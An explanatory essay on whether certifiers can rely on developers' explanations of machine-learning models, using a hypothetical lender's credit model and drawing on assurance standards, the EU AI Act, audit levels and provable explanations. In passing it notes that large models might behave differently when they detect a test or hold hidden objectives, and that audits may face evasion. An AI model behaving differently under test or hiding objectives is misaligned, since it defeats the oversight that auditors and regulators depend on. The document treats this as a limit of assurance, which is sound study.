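# Certifying AI explanations supplied by developers when their correctness cannot be verified

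## What developers tell certifiers about how a model works

In certification, an independent organisation, called the certification body, checks whether a product, process or company meets stated requirements and issues a certificate if it does. The manufacturer supplies much of the evidence as test reports, design documents and records. If the product contains a machine-learning model, the manufacturer may add an explanation of why the model gives its outputs, either for one case or in general. There is no accepted method for confirming that such an explanation is correct.

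*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 interviews, held from January to March 2024, with specialists in certification and in explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for explaining models. Two interviewees observed that certifiers examine whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct, and have no procedure for checking it. This assumption is tolerable for a gearbox, since the manufacturer at least knows whether the load test took place and what the gauge read. But a developer who runs an explanation tool on a neural network may get a wrong explanation and pass it on in good faith.

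Another interviewee named two further assumptions from conventional software testing that fail for a model that learned its behaviour from data. The first is that one well-chosen test case can represent a whole class of similar inputs. The second is that a competent programmer does not produce errors that look random.

### What a certificate covers

The usual standard for certifying electronic products with a safety function is IEC 61508, and the automotive version is ISO 26262. According to Fresz and colleagues, the manufacturer identifies situations that could injure or kill people, assesses the risk of each, applies prescribed methods against systematic errors, and shows that the probability of random faults stays below a set maximum. An independent body then checks this work against the standard.

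A management-system certificate concerns the company. The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the policies, controls and records an organisation uses to govern its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. ISO (2025) notes that certification of products, processes and services comes under a different document, ISO/IEC 17065. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification body, says that auditors test documentation, controls, committees, risk assessment and complaint handling, partly by sampling. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the EU's AI Act, whose requirements apply to individual AI systems. A company could therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if no outsider had ever examined why one of its models refuses a particular customer.

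*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" only for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. It uses "evaluation" for the broader work of measuring and analysing a system or an organisation. The paper is about companies that build the most capable models, but the distinction applies just as well to a small model in a bank.

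An outside body does not always take part. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the AI Act (2025) includes an internal route, in which the provider assesses its own system. Third-party certification of individual AI systems is also still new. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* describes a pilot in the financial industry, and the RAI Institute, a non-profit, ran one at ATB Financial, a Canadian lender, with a certification scheme for individual uses of AI. Research has not supplied a standard procedure either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews work on auditing integrated AI systems and finds that fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard or certification, and over half give the auditor no explicit role.

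### A lender's model

Suppose a lender uses a model with 40 inputs to decide loan applications. The developer wants a certificate and states that refusals depend on income, debt and payment history, and not on postcode.

The model is invented, but companies that supply lenders do make such statements. myFICO's *What's not in my FICO® Scores*, a page for consumers about the American credit score, lists "Where you live" among the facts the score does not take into account. Applicants, regulators and courts have traditionally insisted on an explanation when a lender refuses credit, according to a white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, and explanations are harder to give when the score depends on hundreds of interacting variables.

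Suppose postcode is one of the 40 inputs, so the input list alone can't show whether it affects decisions. If the developer had left postcode out, a certifier could confirm that from the list, but other inputs might still stand in for it. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, includes advice to watch for hidden proxies. The developer's claim that "postcode plays no part" is specific enough that a single refusal would refute it if changing only the postcode turned it into an approval. The claim that "refusals rest on income, debt and payment history" is less specific, because it leaves open how much each of them counts and what the remaining inputs contribute.

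### Kinds of explanation

The developer might support the statement with a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. For one refused applicant, this gives 40 numbers, $a_1, \dots, a_{40}$, perhaps including 0.45 for debt, 0.30 for income, 0.20 for payment history and 0 for postcode. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to get the numbers. One is to delete or replace an input and record how far the output moves. Another, used by the tool LIME, is to fit a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near the case in question. A third, the idea behind SHAP, is to average what an input adds across many combinations of the other inputs. The practitioners whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed often used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, though they doubted its reliability.

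A list of this kind is a local explanation, which holds at most for inputs close to that applicant's. The developer has to generalise from many such lists to say that postcode plays no part in *any* refusal. Single scores can also hide interactions, such as postcode mattering only for applicants with low incomes.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the outcome, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with £6,000 more in yearly income. Fresz and colleagues point out that such explanations contain little information by design, enough for an applicant to contest the decision or adapt to it, but too little for a stranger to reconstruct the model. This makes them less suitable for certifiers than for applicants. The statement about income can be true even if a different postcode would also have secured the loan, and the developer could make it without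 having checked whether postcode matters.

If the lender has a language model read the applications, there may be a chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. It might run: debt is high against income, two payments were late, so refuse. Sun writes the process as two steps. The model produces a reasoning text $r$ from the input $x$, and then an answer $\hat{y}$ from both:

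$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$$

In the second expression, the answer depends on the text but also directly on $x$, which includes the postcode. An input can therefore influence the answer without appearing in the text. Researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to improve model performance, and Sun warns that a coherent trace may still justify an answer after the fact. Some systems produce the answer first and a free-text rationale second, so the rationale cannot have influenced the answer.

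In mechanistic interpretability, researchers break the network into parts and try to link particular circuits to particular behaviours. The lender's developer might report that a group of units computes something like the ratio of debt to income and drives refusals, and that no important path leads from postcode to the output. This kind of explanation comes closest to what the certifier wants to know, but it takes the most work to produce. Sun notes that, for language models, an explanation that matches selected internal signals may still capture only part of the computation.

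The last kind is a description of how the developer built and trained the model. The ICO calls this a process-based explanation, while an outcome-based one deals with a particular decision. It covers where the training data came from, who chose them, how the team assessed their quality, how it split them between training and testing, and what it did about bias. The lender's developer could describe which past loans it used and what steps it took to keep location from affecting the score. Much of this work leaves records that a certifier can examine with familiar methods. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, in *AI Certification*, a summary of two German studies with practitioners, expect certification of AI to rely mainly on analysis of the development process, with methods for explaining models as an aid rather than a comprehensive solution. But a record of the steps taken to keep location from affecting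 the score doesn't show whether they worked.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and it is usually what "correctness" means in this literature. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, they describe a program that learned to write explanations from human-written examples. Its output will read well but need not reflect the model's computation. They also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

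The lender's explanation is very plausible because it cites income, debt and payment history, the factors any loan officer would expect. It would sound right whether or not it was true.

Having an expert read the explanation does not help much. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A reader's verdict measures plausibility instead. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how errors in explanations affect readers. The researchers simulated a classifier so that they knew the true explanation of each decision, then showed 200 participants explanations that overlapped with the truth by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions less well at 70% and 55% than with fully correct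 explanations; the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings of their own understanding tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. The participants were not certifiers, and the task was an abstract one with curves on a screen, but the result gives little reason to expect that a careful reader will sense when an explanation is somewhat wrong.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will deviate from the model somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A judgment of degree is awkward for a certification body, which has to either issue the certificate or withhold it.

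### Why an accuracy figure is easier to check

A certifier who doubts the developer's accuracy figure can check it by running the model on past loans that the developer did not use in training and counting how often its predictions match the lender's repayment records.

Explanations usually have no answer key to check them against, as Baer and colleagues stress. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of key. One covers facts about borrowers, such as whether people in some postcodes default more often, which loan data can show. The other covers facts about the model, such as whether it uses postcode. The certifier needs the second kind, which is hard to get with real data. Testing what an input contributes requires removing it, normally by substituting another value, and the altered applicant may be unlike anyone in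 the training data. The model's output for such an applicant may reveal little about ordinary cases. Different tools can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, which is the starting point of *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have devised indirect measures of faithfulness, but these rest on differing assumptions.

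There is still a correct answer about how a model works. In the study by Fresz and colleagues, an interviewee with a background in neuroscience held that the only possible explanation of an AI system is its complete calculation from input to output. Anyone with access can inspect that calculation, but it is far too long for a person to follow. Certifiers lack a short version of it and a way to check whether such a version is correct.

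### Whether explanations belong in certification

Fresz and colleagues found two main opinions among their interviewees. Some expected explanations to have little influence on certification. They said that regulators have other instruments, such as performance thresholds, and that in complex applications explanations are either not robust enough or too intricate to be useful. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, said that explanations had exposed faults early in development. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that finds defects should be part of it, even if its quality cannot be quantified. They saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property), with human inspectors still in charge. Almost all interviewees agreed that explainability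 cannot truly be measured, or that measuring it would at least require user studies.

Eight of the 15 expected a medium impact on certification, three a low impact, three between low and medium, and one between medium and high. Fresz and colleagues recruited from their own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so these counts are a poor guide to opinion across the profession. The disagreement between the two who had raised the problem of incorrect evidence is more informative. One considered explanations a helpful asset, while the other thought them relevant only once somebody can give guarantees.

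The case from experience is weaker than it looks, because certification needs a much more reliable tool than debugging does. A developer who uses SHAP to find faults can tolerate frequent errors, since the team can check by other means whether a feature it flags, such as postcode, is really a problem. A certifier who reads that postcode plays no part is relying on SHAP to have missed nothing. Fresz and colleagues write that moving from debugging to certification requires more definitive guarantees, or at least estimates of confidence, and that work on these is underdeveloped. *Explainable AI* (2026) takes a more hopeful view, contrasting "trust by understanding" with "trust by performance" and arguing that certification by performance alone leaves biases undetected and liability unclear. That may well be so, but an explanation adds understanding only to the extent that it is faithful to the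 model.

It is unclear who should be responsible when a developer supplies wrong evidence in good faith. A dishonest developer can use established methods to generate almost any explanation, but is then to blame for the deception. Suppose instead that the lender's developer ran a reputable tool, got a zero for postcode and reported it honestly, and that after certification someone finds thousands of applications that were refused because of postcode. Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their evidence is correct, though they can hardly do so with present methods. Or certifiers could investigate how the evidence was produced, which would require a thorough knowledge of AI, and of explanation methods in particular.

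## What certification rules accept as evidence

*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a page from the US government agency NTIA, repeats a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system "has successfully met some pre-established criteria". A certifier can therefore certify an explanation as correct only if someone has already set criteria for correctness.

The most detailed rules on acceptable evidence come from accountancy. Companies hire accountants to report on many things besides their accounts, such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a law. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the international board that writes auditing standards (the IAASB), governs that work. It binds accountants and anyone else who claims to follow it. A certification body working under ISO/IEC 17065 need not follow it, but also has to decide when a claim is checkable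 and how much evidence is enough.

The American counterpart is AT-C 105, from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. It is based on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2016). A proposed revision, now under discussion, would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026).

### Suitable criteria

Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner who will sign the report must establish that certain preconditions hold. The AICPA's *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements* lists the main ones in AT-C 105: the subject matter is appropriate, the criteria are suitable and available to users, and the practitioner expects to obtain the necessary evidence. ISAE 3000 contains all three.

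Under the IAASB standard, a subject is appropriate if it is "identifiable and capable of consistent measurement or evaluation against the applicable criteria". These criteria, or benchmarks, are suitable if they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is the main obstacle for explanations, because different practitioners who use the criteria in similar circumstances must be able to reach reasonably consistent results. If one practitioner checked the lender's explanation with SHAP and another with LIME, they might get different scores for postcode and would have no rule for choosing between them. A looser requirement, such as that an explanation be "accurate and meaningful", would also fail, because the standard excludes "vague descriptions of expectations".

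The standard allows the developer to write its own criteria. It might define a correct explanation as one that matches the output of a named version of SHAP, run with stated settings, to within 0.05 per input. Two practitioners would then reach the same conclusion, but only about whether the explanation matched the tool's output, whereas applicants and regulators want to know what the model does with postcode. Specially written criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its users.

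These rules do not require proof. The standard states that evidence will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive", and practitioners do report on quantities that nobody can measure well. The AICPA guide notes that greenhouse gas figures often carry significant uncertainty, which the practitioner cannot reduce by doing more work. It calls for disclosing that uncertainty, for example by giving a range of reasonable values. This approach is hard to apply to an explanation such as SHAP's 0.45 for debt. An engineer can estimate the accuracy of a meter and a conversion factor, but nobody has a comparable figure for how far the 0.45 lies from the truth. Nor can anyone be sure that SHAP was the appropriate technique for this model, and the guide does not count errors from inappropriate techniques as measurement uncertainty.

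If a precondition is missing and the parties cannot fix it, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it, in which case the report must not cite the standard. A practitioner who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing. One who stays must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to conclude. If suitable criteria exist for one aspect of the subject, the practitioner may instead report on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest.

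### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB standard provides for two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level" and then gives a positive opinion that the company has complied with the law in question, in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less, perhaps examining fewer items or relying more on questions to staff, and accepts a higher risk. The practitioner then words the conclusion negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied, and must add in the report that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. American practitioners call the two services an examination and a review.

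Practitioners may not use limited assurance as a fallback for an explanation that nobody can fully verify. A subject that is not appropriate for reasonable assurance is not appropriate for limited assurance either, and the AICPA guide has the same rule for examinations and reviews. A practitioner who set out to give reasonable assurance also may not switch to limited assurance because the evidence was insufficient.

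The reason is that a misstatement is defined as a difference between what the company reports and the appropriate measurement under the criteria. Without criteria, there is no appropriate measurement for the report to differ from. A practitioner who wrote that nothing had come to light about the lender's explanation would be telling the truth, but only because no misstatement could have been found. The phrase "in all material respects" does not help either. It lets a practitioner overlook small errors, which is attractive when faithfulness comes in degrees, but someone still has to be able to tell a small error from a large one.

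Limited assurance requires less work than reasonable assurance, but the subject must still be measurable. A single report may give separate conclusions on different aspects of the subject, some with limited assurance and others with reasonable assurance.

### The developer's signature

The lender's developer would probably be willing to put its explanation in writing and sign it. Auditors call such a statement from management a written representation, and ISA 580 is their standard on these. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009) treats representations as necessary evidence but says they "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". The New Zealand edition, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, has the same wording. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* says the board began revising the standard in 2004, partly because of concerns that auditors might be relying too much on representations.

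Auditors need these statements because they cannot establish some facts without them. For example, an auditor cannot conclude that management has handed over all the relevant information without asking whether it has. The FRC edition applies the rule even to management's intentions, such as its plans for an investment, which an outsider cannot observe. The auditor still needs other evidence, such as whether management has carried out its stated plans in the past.

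A developer's signed explanation of a model is weaker evidence than managers' signed statement of intent, because managers know what they intend and the developer has no such direct knowledge of why the model refuses people. The IAASB standard requires practitioners to consider whether the signers "can be expected to be well-informed on the particular matters". It also makes the developer responsible for having a reasonable basis for what it reports, and the practitioner's later check does not replace that basis.

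The same standard's rules of thumb treat other evidence as more reliable if it comes from outside the company, if the practitioner obtained it directly, or if it is documentary. Evidence from inside the company is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. A SHAP printout from the developer is a document, but it comes from inside the company and the practitioner did not produce it. The standard lets practitioners accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise, which is close to the habit that interviewees described to Fresz and colleagues. But a genuine printout can still be wrong, and a practitioner who doubts the reliability of information has to do further work to resolve the doubt. More printouts are unlikely to resolve it, since more evidence "may not compensate for its poor quality".

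### Verifying a claim and validating it

ISO/IEC 17029 (2019) sets rules for bodies that confirm claims through verification or validation, both of which need objective evidence. Under the standard, verification confirms that claims about past events or results already obtained are truthful, while validation confirms that claims about an intended future use or projected outcome are plausible. For example, a body would verify a factory's emissions for last year and validate the savings its owner expects from a new boiler.

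"Plausibility" here means that the evidence and assumptions support a forecast, whereas researchers on explanations use the word to mean persuasiveness. A certifier therefore cannot validate the lender's explanation just because it sounds right.

A developer might claim that SHAP gave postcode a score of zero for 500 refused applicants on 3 March. A certifier can verify this past event from the logs or by running the tool again. The claim "Postcode plays no part in refusals" is about a model that already exists, so it also needs verification, meaning the certifier would have to confirm that it is true. "Postcode will play no part next year" is a projection, which a certifier could validate with evidence that the lender will not change the model and that next year's applicants will resemble this year's. But that evidence would be of little use unless somebody had already verified the claim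 about the current model, so validation does not remove the need to verify the explanation.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act lists the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so the lender's model must meet the Act's requirements on documentation, transparency and human oversight. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for deployers, in this case the lender, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output.

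Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the Act sets no threshold for fidelity and names no method of verification, although the word "correctly" seems to require faithfulness. They argue that, on a permissive reading, a developer could satisfy Article 14 with saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that seem to matter but may give no grounds for believing that the interpretation is correct.

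Annex IV lists the technical documentation the developer must prepare, including the system's general logic and the main design choices with the reasons for them. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that harm them, and of the main elements of the decision. The lender, not the developer, must provide that explanation, and does so after the decision and outside the conformity assessment. In these provisions, the Act requires explanations to exist and be usable, but it does not specify how to test whether they are faithful.

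The Act also does not require an outsider to examine the lender's model. Under Article 43, the developer of a credit-scoring system assesses for itself whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The developer of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the official European standards, in which case it may choose self-assessment instead. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's own procedure, which often involves a notified body. The Act therefore does not require the lender's explanation to be certified.

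Under Annex VII, a notified body, where one takes part, examines the technical documentation, can demand further evidence or tests, and runs its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it. It can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. A body checking an explanation would probably need that access early, since the documents contain only the developer's account.

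The 2026 amendments postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. The delay was partly because the harmonised standards were late. These are the official European standards that turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. A threshold for faithfulness would belong in these standards, but none of them appears to set one. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification on explainability, describes methods that developers can choose from and gives guidance on when to use them, but it does not set a pass mark for certifiers.

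### How far an auditor takes the company's word

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts on trust. The dates are the paper's estimates as of January 2026.

| Level | Reliance on the company's word | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|
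| AAL-1, limited | Takes the company's statements largely at face value, alongside its own tests of one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already; pilots had taken place |
| AAL-2, moderate | Uses the company's documents as a guide, but concludes mainly from direct evidence; assumes no active deception | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
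| AAL-3, high | Checks everything material directly; assumes that its monitoring works | Extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Assumes that the company may be trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all companies in this group and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The 2027 dates depended on large investments starting soon. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for an audit at AAL-1 to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

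An AAL-1 auditor can report what its own tests found, but where it has only the company's statement, that would not be sufficient evidence under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

Higher levels of the scale also protect the auditor against careless and then dishonest companies, but the lender's developer may be neither, and its explanation could still be wrong. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described. If they repeated the SHAP analysis, they would get the same zero for postcode and miss anything the first analysis had missed. AAL-3 adds full access to the model and "comprehensive interpretability research". That might expose such an error, but the auditor would then need a way to tell whether the new explanation was any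 more faithful than the old one.

### Three narrower claims about postcode

The claim "postcode plays no part" covers every possible applicant and every way postcode might matter. Since the rules allow a practitioner to report on one aspect of a subject, the claim could be split into narrower ones.

A narrower claim gives the reasons for refusals: "Refusals result from income, debt and payment history, and nothing inside the model carries postcode to the output." This is the closest to what the developer wants to state, but for a neural network it supports neither level of assurance, because practitioners lack criteria that would lead them to consistent results. Seth and Sankarapu reach a similar view of claims that a property is absent from a model's internal workings. They argue that tests of behaviour are often adequate for limits on bias or robustness but cannot establish that a model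 has no hidden objective, and that research on internal computations is not mature enough to establish this on its own. They are discussing much larger models, which might behave differently when they detect a test, so a credit model is an easier case. If the lender used a simple scorecard with one fixed weight per input, a practitioner could confirm that postcode had no direct effect by checking that its weight was zero.

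Another claim concerns the developer's work: "From January to June 2025, the developer ran the location checks in its written procedure on every version of the model, and a named manager approved the results." The procedure supplies the criteria, and two practitioners with the same records should agree on whether the developer followed it. Limited assurance, based on interviews and a selection of records, is realistic here. Reasonable assurance would require more, probably including evidence that the controls worked throughout the six months, and a certifier who arrives after training has finished cannot watch them operate. The practitioner would need a good reason to choose limited assurance at the start, and could not switch to it later because records were missing. Neither level of assurance would show that the checks themselves were effective.

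The last claim is about decisions: "For each of the 20,000 applications decided in 2025, replacing the postcode area with any of the other 499 areas where the lender operates, and changing nothing else, leaves the model's decision the same." A practitioner with access to the model can test every case in just under ten million runs, which takes little computing for a model with 40 inputs. Any competent colleague would get the same answer, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. The practitioner could then give reasonable assurance on the claim after also confirming that this is the model the lender actually uses, a step that Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-2. Some of the altered applicants are unlike any real person, but this does not affect the result because the claim concerns only what the model outputs for them.

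This claim can be checked because it is narrow. Postcode could still affect an applicant's score without changing the decision, which would matter if the lender set interest rates by score. Other inputs could also act as proxies for postcode, and changing the postcode alone would not reveal this. The IAASB standard suggests that a practitioner reporting on one part of a subject should consider whether that part meets users' needs and whether the company has left out parts with less favourable results. A rejected applicant who suspects that her neighbourhood counted against her is likely to care about proxies as much as the postcode, so the report would have to state plainly that it does not cover them.

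## The case for giving unverified explanations no weight

A certifier that can test the lender's decisions directly might ignore the developer's account of them, on the grounds that an explanation nobody can check makes people more confident without giving them more evidence. On this view, the certificate should rest on measured performance, or the developer should use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation.

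Probability theory makes the argument more precise. Let $H$ stand for "postcode plays no part in refusals" and $E$ for the developer's SHAP analysis giving postcode a zero. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The ratio $P(E \mid H) / P(E \mid \neg H)$ measures how strongly the zero supports the developer's statement. Suppose SHAP gives a zero in 95% of cases where postcode plays no part. The odds in favour of the statement rise 19-fold if SHAP also gives a zero in 5% of cases where postcode matters, but only 1.6-fold if it does so in 60% of them. A certifier with no way of checking explanations does not know which of these two rates is right.

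An unknown ratio is not the same as a ratio of one, and a reputable tool presumably does better than chance. But certifiers would have to guess the ratio, and their guesses could differ widely, which would fail the accountants' requirement of reasonably consistent results. Judging by the experiment of Baer and colleagues, certifiers also cannot count on readers to discount a doubtful explanation themselves.

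*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) summarises *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) as warning that explanations in medicine can mislead unless someone has assured their faithfulness. Shakhovska and her co-authors add that a convincing explanation makes a wrong answer look trustworthy just when a person most needs a warning.

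### Certifying by specification and test

Landgrebe (2022) argues in *Certifiable AI* that certifiers should stop waiting for explanations of neural networks. He defines an explanation as an exact or nearly exact causal account of how a model gets from input to output, like the account Maxwell's equations give of electromagnetic fields. He thinks nobody can give one for a deep neural network, because its millions or billions of interacting terms do not fit into a causal model. In his view, tools such as SHAP offer only an interpretation, which gives readers a subjective sense of what the model is doing. One could measure how far readers agree on what an interpretation means, but their agreement would not show that the model works that way.

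His alternative follows the example of aircraft. Engineers cannot model lift exactly, he writes, but they can specify the conditions under which an aircraft may take off, fly and land, and test the aircraft against those conditions. AI developers would likewise state requirements for behaviour, security, reliability and other qualities, and certifiers would test whether the system meets them.

Seth and Sankarapu question the comparison, arguing that certification works for aircraft and medical devices partly because people understand comparatively well how they fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. The lender can at least list the permitted range of each of its model's 40 inputs, but an economic downturn could still bring applicants unlike those in the tests.

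In addition to testing, Landgrebe would build systems so that the last steps follow fixed rules. In his example, an electricity company's chatbot uses statistical components to translate a customer's message into logical formulas. A theorem prover matches these to a known request, such as cancelling a contract, and a rules engine carries it out, or passes the message to a person if nothing matches. The last two steps are predictable, but the guarantee depends on a correct translation. If the statistical components mistranslate a complaint as a cancellation, the rules engine will cancel the contract.

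The lender could add a similar final step that permits a refusal only if debt exceeds 40% of income or the applicant has missed two payments. A certifier could check that step and confirm that every refusal had at least one of these grounds. But the network's decisions about applicants who met either condition could still depend on postcode.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) calls for using interpretable models instead. For the lender, this could mean replacing the network with a scorecard. The scorecard's fixed weights are the whole model, so it needs no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. The lender can also measure whether the scorecard predicts repayment as well as the network does.

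Even a model simple enough to read directly can be misinterpreted. Landgrebe notes that in an ordinary regression model, removing one important input changes the statistics for the others. If the developer refits the scorecard without postcode, the weights on other inputs may shift to make up for it. The zero weight for postcode would be correct, but it would not rule out other inputs acting as proxies for it.

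Decision trees can also mislead by including conditions that did not affect the decision. Suppose a tree first checks whether the applicant lives in area 12, then whether debt exceeds 40% of income, and refuses applicants with high debt wherever they live. For a refused applicant from area 12, the path through the tree is "area 12, debt over 40%, refuse", although living in area 12 made no difference. Even a certifier who can see the whole model needs a definition of which inputs count as reasons.

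In *Trustable Explainable AI*, an overview of logic-based explanation methods, Marques-Silva (2026) calls the proposal to use interpretable models "largely discredited". That seems too strong for a scorecard when the question is as simple as whether postcode has any weight. But he agrees with the sceptics that methods such as SHAP and LIME offer no guarantee and can produce wrong results. He proposes defining explanations so exactly that a computer can prove them correct.

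### Explanations that can be proved correct

An exact explanation in this sense is a set of inputs that is enough to settle the decision. Let $v$ be the applicant, $\kappa(v)$ the model's decision and $S$ a set of inputs. The set explains the decision if

$$\text{for every possible } x: \quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

and if no input can be left out of $S$ without breaking this condition. For example, "debt and income" explains a refusal if every applicant with the same debt and income gets a refusal, whatever the other 38 inputs. The sceptics can accept such an explanation because it is either right or wrong, and any competent assessor can use the same definition.

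Checking every possible applicant is usually infeasible, but *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to avoid this for models in which raising an input never lowers the output. Its example is a model that grades students. The final score is either the mark for an optional project or $0.3 \times \text{quiz} + 0.6 \times \text{exam} + 0.1 \times \text{homework}$, whichever is higher. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more earns an A. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project, which gives 9.5 and an A.

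The algorithm takes the marks one at a time and lets each vary freely. It runs the model once with the free marks at 0 and once with them at 10. If the grade is the same both times, it must be the same for all values in between, so the explanation doesn't need the mark and it stays free. If the grades differ, the mark is part of the explanation and goes back to its original value.

| Mark tested | Grade with free marks at 0 | Grade with free marks at 10 | Part of the explanation? |
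|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | Yes |
| Exam | E | A | Yes |
| Homework | A | A | No |
| Project (homework still free) | A | A | No |

The explanation is therefore the quiz and the exam, because any student with 10 in both gets an A. The algorithm runs the model twice per input, so about 80 times for the lender's model, and needs no access to the model's internals. A certifier who receives such a list from the developer can confirm that it is sufficient with two runs, one with all the unlisted inputs at their lowest values and one with them all at their highest.

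Marques-Silva and colleagues compared this method with Anchor, a widely known tool that also selects a set of inputs but gives no guarantee. In 64.1% of the 39 cases in a bankruptcy-risk dataset, and 18.8% of the 69 cases in a medical one, some possible combination of input values fitted Anchor's explanation but got a different prediction. The test is strict because it counts combinations that may never occur in practice, but a certifier checking the claim that postcode plays no part in *any* refusal needs to be just as strict.

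A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation, and Marques-Silva reports that researchers have found bugs in publicly available logic-based tools. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) addressed this by proving the algorithms for monotonic models correct in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generating the code from the proofs. They also showed that the algorithms apply to a larger family of models, which they call stable classifiers. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) extended the certified work to listing explanations, again focusing on monotonic models.

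### How far exact explanations reach

The lender's model might not qualify, because the method needs inputs with a natural order, such as debt, and postcode has none. The developer could replace postcode with a number, such as the area's past default rate, and build the model so that a higher rate never helps an applicant. The certifier would also have to confirm that the model is monotonic, because otherwise the proof would depend on another unverified statement by the developer.

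A decision can also have several correct explanations. One refusal might follow from debt and income, and also from payment history and the area's default rate. Which explanation the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tests the inputs. If the developer always has it test the area's rate first, the explanation will omit the rate unless changing it alone could overturn the refusal. An explanation that omits the rate therefore proves that changing the rate alone would not overturn that applicant's refusal, which is useful to know, but it does not prove that the rate has no role in combination with other inputs.

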